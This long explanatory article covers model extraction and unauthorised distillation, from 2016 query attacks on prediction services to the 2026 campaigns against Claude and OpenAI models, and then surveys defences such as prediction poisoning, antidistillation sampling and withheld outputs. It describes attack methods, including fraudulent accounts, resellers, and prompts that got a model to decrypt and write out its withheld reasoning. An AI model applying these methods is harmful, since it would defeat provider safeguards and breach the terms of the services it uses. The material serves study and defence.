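Early attacks on commercial prediction services were cheap. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. At BigML's prices of 10 cents to 5 dollars per 1,000 queries, copying the tree would have cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars.

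A decision tree sorts each input by a series of tests, such as whether a person's income exceeds some amount, until the input reaches an endpoint. BigML returned a confidence value that depended on the training records at that endpoint. If 37 of 41 records there had the predicted label, the value might be 0.90244, which few other endpoints would share. An attacker could change one feature at a time and watch for a new value, which meant the input had reached a different endpoint. This let the attacker reconstruct the tests one by one.

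Large image classifiers have too many parameters for such methods, so attackers made approximate copies instead. One early approach starts with a few of the target's training images and alters them slightly to find where the target's answer changes. According to *D-ADD* (2025), copies made this way trace the boundaries between classes but classify much less accurately than those made by other methods.

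Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced a more practical attack, Knockoff Nets, in 2019. Atli and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, describe an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or what its classes mean. The attacker submits ordinary photographs from the public ImageNet collection, records the target's probabilities for every class, and uses them to further train a published network already trained on images. If the target identifies bird species, most of the photographs will contain no birds, but the probabilities are still useful because they show which species the target associates with a given shape or colour. An adaptive version also learns which kinds of photographs are worth submitting.

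Atli and colleagues tested the Knockoff Nets attack on five image classifiers. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked well even when the copy's architecture differed from the target's, provided that both had started from pre-trained networks. Part of the copy's performance therefore came from its pre-trained network rather than from the target.

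Attackers without suitable photographs can generate their own inputs. They train a generator network to produce images on which the target and the copy disagree, then train the copy on the target's answers to those images. Training the generator requires the target's gradients, which measure how a small change to an image would affect the target's answer. The attacker cannot compute these gradients directly, so one such attack, MAZE, estimates them by submitting slightly altered images. It therefore needs millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

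In 2023 several groups applied the same idea to chatbots. The developers of Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala further trained open language models on the output of proprietary ones, and *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) lists all three as reported successes. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained their own imitations of ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated the imitations' answers highly because they were fluent, confident and well organised. But on a benchmark of factual questions, models trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did no better than before this training, and some did worse. More imitation data brought their style closer to ChatGPT's without making them more reliable.

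That result applies to broad imitation of everyday chat, but developers have since concentrated on particular skills and on answers that include the reasoning steps. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many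 times.

According to Interconnects, a modest amount of data from the leading model can greatly improve another model at a skill its laboratory has not yet learned to train by itself. A student can even outperform its teacher, as Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet at one time outperformed the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But the results are hard to predict. Answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Collecting the prompts, which may number about a million, is often harder than getting them answered.

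### The campaigns reported in 2026

Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind. The 2026 accusations concern unauthorised distillation by organised groups.

In February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. In a memo to the US Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, of using disguised methods to copy American models.

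The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them with "high confidence" to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
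| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of other answers; uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; computer use; vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

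MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This gives a student model worked examples to learn from, even if the steps differ from those Claude actually took.

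Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers who spread requests over many accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single prompt could look harmless, such as one telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Anthropic inferred distillation from tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill and sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

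Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. Gudibande and colleagues had found that their imitations of ChatGPT picked up some of its caution and produced less toxic text than the models they started from. These statements are compatible because a student model can learn politeness from ordinary answers, but has little chance to learn refusals if its training data contain only coding problems.

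On 30 September, OpenAI described a smaller and more specialised campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It targeted the reasoning traces that OpenAI withholds from users. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. They did not break the encryption. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and by 28 July it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It then stopped the campaign, banned accounts and fixed the flaw. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, citing security reasons.

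Three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, had made a wider accusation on 8 September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the knowledge of the Chinese government. They recommended that American AI companies:

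1. detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit or subscriptions with the traffic of a large firm;
2. subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data;
3. share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look unremarkable on each.

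### Replies to the accusations

DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025. When R1 appeared that January, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on their models' output. DeepSeek's researchers denied to the referees of their *Nature* paper, published that September, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. They said its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports the reactions of two outside researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the denial as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper, could not be certain, but because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method, he thought it was good enough to work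 without such examples.

The denial covers only R1 and reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it does not address Anthropic's later report about Claude. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial. Part of the agencies' case against R1 is also weak. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than six months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

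China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In a fuller text of its statement, the commerce ministry also said that American companies, by their own account, distil Chinese models extensively, and that some of them impose unfair geographical restrictions on users (Xinhua, 2026, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告*).

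Distillation has also happened in the other direction at least once. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines did the initial training of its model Inkling independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning it on example answers. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, and Thinking Machines had a legal way to use the model. The example therefore supports the claim that distillation is normal practice, but it doesn't justify using false accounts to get around a provider's terms.

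The two governments were somewhat closer in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that collecting model output could sometimes amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where such theft had occurred, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

Other critics see a double standard in the American companies' complaints, because these companies built their own models on other people's writing. The Decoder reported that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft and added, "yes, you read that right". Western laboratories also pay experts in fields such as mathematics and medicine to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, regards as distillation from humans. Chinese laboratories get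 similar material from models because it is far cheaper. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also prefers to distil from models. Text taken from the web without permission is a closer parallel than the experts' work, because the experts agreed to supply training data and Anthropic did not.

### How much did the copying contribute?

A provider can count requests, examine their content and trace accounts, but only the company accused of copying knows which answers it used for training. Measuring their effect on the finished model would require training the same base model twice, with and without those answers, and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this, so they have to estimate the gain from the volume of traffic and from what they know about training.

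After Anthropic's report, Lambert estimated for Interconnects how much the reported exchanges could have improved the companies' models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have had a negligible effect on a large model. Those attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax, at an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, would together contain about 150 to 400 billion tokens. One of the training sets for Olmo 3, of a kind that developers could build from such answers, had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considered a set ten times that size reasonable. The two companies could therefore have collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. Lambert still did not think distillation was crucial to their abilities, partly because it takes research to turn another model's answers into useful training data.

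Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of the Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence of how much effort the companies made, and MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that it valued the answers, but neither shows how much better the companies' models became.

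Sources quoted in the Reuters report in AsiaOne have the same disagreement. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert and Beren both argue that distillation matters less than it once did. They say it is most useful for giving a model a start in a new field, while a growing share of the final performance comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. The agencies' advisory claims that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late to affect that model.

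Even if distillation has contributed a lot so far, we cannot infer from that what would happen if the companies lost access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some of them. Independent laboratories would suffer most, while large technology companies have valuable data of their own, and Chinese suppliers could meet any new demand for human-written examples. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more concerned about what the companies have already gained, arguing that each generation of American models they distil leaves a lasting improvement in Chinese AI, just as AI systems are starting to speed up the development of their successors.

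## Can answers be altered so that a copy learns less from them?

The US agencies' advice to alter the answers sent to suspected distillers is hard to follow, because an altered answer has to be poor training data but still useful to a customer in case the suspicion is wrong. Researchers first tried this with image classifiers, whose owners can distort the probabilities without changing the top class. Chatbots normally return only text, so their owners have to change the words.

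### Bending a classifier's probabilities

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who introduced the Knockoff Nets attack, later proposed a defence called prediction poisoning. The model's owner looks for false probabilities that turn the copy's training gradient as far as possible from its true direction.

Let $y$ be the true probabilities and $\tilde y$ the ones the service returns. The matrix $G$ has one row per class, which holds the gradient of the student's log-probability for that class with respect to the student's weights. Training on $y$ moves the weights in the direction $G^\top y$, so the owner solves

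$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\lVert \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\lVert G^\top \tilde y\rVert} - \frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

under three conditions: $\tilde y$ must be a valid set of probabilities, lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $y$, and have the same top class. Both fractions have length one, so the objective is largest when they point in opposite directions. The owner cannot see the attacker's student and computes $G$ from a stand-in network.

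For the blurred picture, the true probabilities of car, garbage truck and carrot were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The student predicted 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, which gave gradients of 0.20, −0.25 and 0.05. This example treats the student's three logits as its only weights. If the owner may change the probabilities by 0.60 in total, the service can return 0.64, 0.05 and 0.31. The gradients become −0.04, 0.05 and −0.01, which point in exactly the opposite direction, so the student moves away from the true probabilities. Car is still the most likely answer, but a customer who relies on the probabilities now sees a 5% chance of a garbage truck instead of 35%. With a total change of 0.50 or less, the owner could turn the gradient only part of the way.

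An attacker can avoid this by training on the label "car" alone, which the poisoning leaves unchanged. The student then learns more slowly than it would from unaltered probabilities, but just as fast as it would from a service that returns only labels. Prediction poisoning can therefore remove only the extra information in the probabilities. To slow the student further, the owner would have to return wrong labels, which would also mislead customers.

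### Antidistillation sampling

To mislead a student trained on a chatbot's answers, a defender has to change which tokens the chatbot outputs. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, called ADS. It still picks each token at random, but first raises the probability of tokens that would make a student worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.

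The owner doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so a small model serves as a proxy. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on the chosen task. If the proxy took one training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $x$, its loss would change by

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that learning this token would make the proxy worse. ADS adds this term, which Savani and colleagues call a penalty, to the teacher's own score for the token:

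$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Calculating $\Delta$ directly would take a separate gradient and a full run through the task's test data for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. The researchers found a shortcut. For very small steps, $\Delta/\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients, $\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P), \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\rangle$. An inner product is the same in either order, so the owner can swap the two roles. Instead of training the proxy on each token and measuring the damage, the owner damages the proxy once, by moving its weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, and measures how much more probable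 each token becomes:

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The defence raises the probability of tokens to which the damaged proxy assigns a higher probability than the healthy one does. The owner stores both proxies, and generating each token requires one pass through the teacher and one through each proxy.

Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that continues a calculation and 0.4 to one that digresses. With a temperature of 1 and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ terms of −0.5 and 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. Halving $\lambda$ gives 0.48 and 0.52, and setting it to zero restores the original probabilities. A very large $\lambda$ raises the probability of even those tokens that the teacher rates near zero, and the text becomes incoherent.

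Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the defence had to work on a student from a different family than the proxy. They tested on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). As a comparison, they raised the teacher's temperature, which also spoils its reasoning. To push the student below the accuracy it had before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher scored only 20%, whereas with ADS the teacher still scored 70%.

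That is still a large loss for customers, since *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured 87% on GSM8K for the same teacher without a defence. The accuracy score also does not reflect damage to the reasoning. In a sample Savani and colleagues published from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", wrote that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, and then solved the problem correctly. The sample at 82% accuracy was readable apart from a few stray words.

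### Retraining the teacher or editing its text

ADS slows the teacher down and leaves visible artefacts in its reasoning. Later defences try to avoid one or both problems by training the teacher beforehand or editing its output afterwards.

DOGe (Defensive Output Generation, 2025) retrains the teacher's last layer. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) express its aim as maximising $\text{Perf}(T) - \lambda\,\text{Perf}(S)$, the teacher's performance minus $\lambda$ times that of a student trained on its outputs. The defended model needs no proxy while it runs, but the owner must retrain it to change the strength of the defence. Hartman and colleagues warn that training on a few benchmarks could make the teacher forget other skills. One of their samples from DOGe, a word problem about savings, contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line".

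A logit adapter adds a small trained correction to the teacher's logits without changing its weights. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) temporarily shift a proxy model's weights so that it predicts the teacher's text less well. They then train the adapter to favour the tokens this worsened proxy prefers, especially where it is unsure. A second objective keeps the adapter close to the original teacher. When the two objectives conflict, the training rule strengthens the first so that the second does not cancel it. The owner can later strengthen or weaken the correction without retraining.

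In tests with the same teacher and student that Savani and colleagues used, the adapter did slightly better than ADS on GSM8K. At a teacher accuracy of 79–80%, the student reached 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with ADS. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the methods were closer. ADS at its strongest setting kept the student's accuracy lowest, but it badly degraded the text. The adapter's clearer advantage is speed. A batch of answers took 31.5 seconds with the adapter, compared with 25.8 for the undefended teacher and 89.2 for ADS.

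Rewriting has produced the most striking results. In Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrites each reasoning trace after the 7-billion-parameter teacher has finished it. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, the researchers had a language model propose candidates, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and looked for the instruction that hurt the students' performance most. On GSM8K, rewriting cut the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-3B student from 57.7% to 8.6% and raised the teacher's from 88.8% to 91.6%.

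The teacher's gain came from the rewriter, a far larger model that corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no stronger model to use for this. The student's loss also has a simpler explanation than subtle rewriting, because the rewriter removed the reasoning from most of the published GSM8K examples. Allouah and colleagues examined all 5,231 of them and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to 2, and that about 72% had at most five words. Ma and colleagues had required rewrites to preserve the meaning of the whole response, but a test that checks only final answers scores these shortened responses as an improvement.

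Gentler edits keep more of the text. Ding and colleagues (2025) remove passages in which the model talks to itself and put each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning for it. Ma and colleagues consider this approach better at preserving meaning but weak against distillation. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) changes both the structure and the wording of a finished reasoning trace.

Hartman and colleagues delete selected sentences instead. They argue that a defence has to be hard to detect, because an attacker can filter out traces that look damaged. Their method, TARS, looks for "thought anchors", sentences on which much of the later reasoning depends, such as a plan or a remark that an earlier step was wrong. It finds them through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Some parts of the network repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and TARS scores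 each sentence by how much of this attention it receives from text well after it. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, starting with plans, self-checks and expressions of doubt, but always keeps the problem statement and the final answer.

The teacher's accuracy therefore cannot fall, and it stayed at 54.7% on MATH at every setting. But the reasoning became harder to use. A language model that judged the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness gave them 4.62 out of 5 before the deletions, 4.05 after ten and 2.56 after thirty. TARS made several students worse on MATH and GSM8K, and it also worked with a larger teacher, Gemma 3 12B, on a harder mathematics set. But it made no difference to the students on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

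*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method that does not make an individual customer's answers worse. According to Hartman and colleagues, it links the random choices behind answers to similar prompts from different accounts. Each answer looks normal on its own, but someone who collects answers through thousands of accounts should get less variety.

### Nine simple defences compared

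*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine simpler defences, such as paraphrasing every answer, in March 2026. Qwen3-14B answered 3,000 mathematics prompts, 3,000 programming prompts and 4,000 general prompts. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each result.

Three of the defences used a second model to paraphrase the answers lightly, moderately or freely. Three others replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Of the remaining three, one removed the reasoning and two cut every answer off, after 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang then tested the students on 500 MATH problems (MATH-500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval+) and a set of conversations that a language model graded from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench).

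Distillation effectiveness compares the student's score on a benchmark $b$ with that of a student trained on undefended answers, so a lower value means more protection. Distillation cost is the share of the teacher's own score that the defence destroys, which is what customers lose:

$$\text{DE}_b = \frac{S_b(\text{student, defended})}{S_b(\text{student, undefended})} \qquad \text{DC}_b = 1 - \frac{S_b(\text{teacher, defended})}{S_b(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

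Removing the reasoning lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 67.8% to 31.4%, so the effectiveness is 31.4 / 67.8 = 0.463. The teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which makes the cost 1 − 12.6 / 78.4 = 0.839. The last two columns of the table average these measures over the three benchmarks.

| Defence | Student on MATH-500 | Student on HumanEval+ | Student on MT-Bench | Average effectiveness of distillation | Average cost to customers |
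|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 1.000 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
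| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Removing the reasoning from answers on MATH-500 was the only one of the 27 combinations of defence and benchmark that gave substantial protection. In the other 26, the student kept at least 93% of its score. Paraphrasing changes the style of a solution but not the method, so the student still learned the method. It also gave customers code that worked less often. Wrong answers also hurt customers more than the copier. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher lost 23.5% of its MATH-500 score and the student lost less than 2%.

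Even the one success is hard to interpret. Jiang attributes it to the missing steps, arguing that a student trained on bare answers learns to skip its own reasoning. However, the teacher's score also collapsed, which is odd because deleting the working from a finished solution should not change the final answer. The removal may have also destroyed many correct answers, in which case the student trained partly on broken data.

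The ratios near 1 are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already capable before it saw the teacher's answers, so a high ratio could mean that the defence failed or that the student had little left to learn. The teacher and student also came from the same family, which may make copying easier. On the other hand, Jiang's attacker did not try to get around the defences. A more careful one could have checked the mathematics with a solver, run the code, and discarded the wrong answers.

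### When the student chooses what to learn from

Most tests of these defences assume that the attacker gives every collected answer equal weight. Allouah and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the teacher moves first and the student responds. The teacher replaces its original distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a released one, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The student then gives more weight to some of the released answers than to others, which produces the distribution it effectively learns from, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. If $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the game is

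$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

where the expectation uses answers drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The teacher wants to make the student's best result as poor as possible. Each side has a budget, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The released teacher must stay close to the original so that customers still get good answers. The student's distribution must stay close to the released one, because the student can select from the teacher's answers but can't invent better ones.

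For a fixed move by the other side, the best replies have a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$$

An answer's value to the student, $v$, is how much training on it would lower the student's loss on the target task. ADS approximates a rule that makes the teacher give high-$v$ answers less often. The attacker can counter this by using some solved problems of their own to estimate $v$ for every trace already collected, then weighting each trace by $e^{\eta v}$ in training, which takes no further queries to the teacher. In the experiments $\eta$ was 0.5, so a trace whose $v$ was four units higher than another's counted about 7.4 times as much. Clear reasoning then dominates the training, and gibberish has little effect.

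A cheaper estimate of $v$ leads to a new defence. Allouah and colleagues define the value of an answer as the gap between the log-probabilities that the teacher and a small proxy give it, on the grounds that a student has most to learn where the teacher is confident and the proxy is not. The teacher's best reply is then a blend of the two models:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\ \pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

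They call this a product of experts and apply it token by token. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.6 while the proxy gives it 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the setting they used for GSM8K, the first token's probability falls to about 0.22, so the teacher in effect writes more like a weaker model.

The table compares this blend with ADS, using the same teacher, proxy and student as Savani and colleagues.

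| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student with equal weights | Student that reweights | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

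On GSM8K, ADS seems to offer a good trade-off when the student weights all its training data equally, because the teacher loses 5 points and the student loses 23. When the student reweights the data, both lose about 5 points. The product of experts gives a slightly better trade-off against the reweighting student and takes less time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge, also rated more of its traces as easy to check.

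These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Dao and colleagues also tested ADS on GSM8K with this teacher and student. At a teacher accuracy of 79%, their student still scored about 50% without any reweighting, compared with 34% in the table. The tuning of the proxy may be one reason. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion one and kept the same $\lambda$, the teacher's accuracy under ADS fell to 21%, and they had to choose a new $\lambda$. The adapter's lead of about three points over ADS is small compared with these differences.

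Simple filters recover less than reweighting. In a separate GSM8K run, Allouah and colleagues discarded traces that contained an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 points under ADS and 5.5 under the product of experts. Reweighting the unfiltered traces instead raised it a further 15.7 and 12.7 points above the filtered results. Dao and colleagues discarded the 20% of traces that a language model predicted least well. At the adapter's strongest setting, this raised the student's score from 34.2% to 44.6%, compared with 41.3% for ADS with the same filter.

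An attacker can also ask the same question several times. Hartman and colleagues simulated an attacker who collected four answers to each MATH problem and kept the longest correct one. This raised the accuracy of a small Gemma student from 7.9% to 11.0% under ADS but left it at about 11.9% under TARS. Even after the attack, the ADS student was therefore slightly less accurate than the TARS student.

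Paraphrasing has not helped attackers so far, but the evidence is limited. Ma and colleagues ran their rewritten traces through a paraphrasing program before training, and the student performed even worse. If those traces resembled the two-word rewrites they published, there was no reasoning left for a paraphrase to restore. Dao and colleagues did not test paraphrasing against their adapter. All these experiments trained students only by imitation, whereas developers often add reinforcement learning.

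## Does withholding part of the output stop copying?

A provider can return less of each answer instead of altering it. An image classification service can round its probabilities, list only the most likely classes, or return a single label with no probabilities. A language model provider can show a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Honest customers receive no false information this way, but a copier can use any output that they can.

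### Rounded scores, short lists and hard labels

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues made the first measurements by rounding the probabilities from multiclass regressions to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attack, and BigML already rounded to five. In the BMW example, an attacker who sees five decimals can compute the gap between the car and truck logits to within about 0.001. The gap between car and carrot can be computed only to within about 0.1, but the attacker can choose other inputs on which carrot scores higher.

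Rounding worked better for decision trees, because the attack used each confidence value to recognise an endpoint. If 37 of 41 training records at one endpoint had the predicted label and 46 of 51 at another, the values might be 0.90244 and 0.90196. Rounded to three decimals, both become 0.902, and the attacker can no longer tell the endpoints apart. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but for two of them the values had to be rounded to two decimals. Rounding made no difference for trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the endpoint.

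Listing only the top few classes hides less than it seems to when there are few classes. With three classes, the two highest probabilities reveal the third, since all three add up to one. With more classes, the effect on a multiclass regression follows from its equations. For any two classes $i$ and $j$ on the list,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j),$$

where $x$ is the input and the $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases. A list of $k$ classes gives $k-1$ such equations per query, while the full list of $c$ classes gives $c-1$. With ten classes, a service that returns the top three supplies two equations instead of nine, so an attacker who relies on these equations needs about 4.5 times as many queries. The attacker must also find inputs that bring every class into the top three. That is a delay, and the OpenAI interface that leaked its models' last layers also returned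 only the top five tokens.

Returning only hard labels delays the attacker more. The table gives the average number of queries Tramèr and colleagues needed and their cost at 50 cents per 1,000, the lowest price Google then allowed model owners to charge.

| Target | With probabilities | With labels only | Increase in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries ($0.02) | 2,050 queries ($1.03) | 50× |
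| Multiclass regression | 260 queries ($0.13) | 26,000 queries ($13) | 100× |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries ($2.71) | 108,200 queries ($54.10) | 20× |

Networks copied from labels alone still agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs, compared with over 99.9% when the attacker saw probabilities. An attacker who accepted 99% agreement could copy a two-class regression with 827 queries. Returning only labels therefore raised the attacker's query fees from cents to dollars, which would deter someone who wanted to save on those fees but not someone who wanted to get past a fraud detector.

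These ratios don't apply to large image classifiers. Copying those networks took 100 queries per parameter, and at that rate a common classifier with 11 million parameters would take over a billion queries. In practice, attackers settle for an approximate copy of a large model, and researchers have long assumed that they may have only labels to build it from. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gave the attacker only the top label in its main experiments, and Oliynyk and colleagues made the same assumption in 2025.

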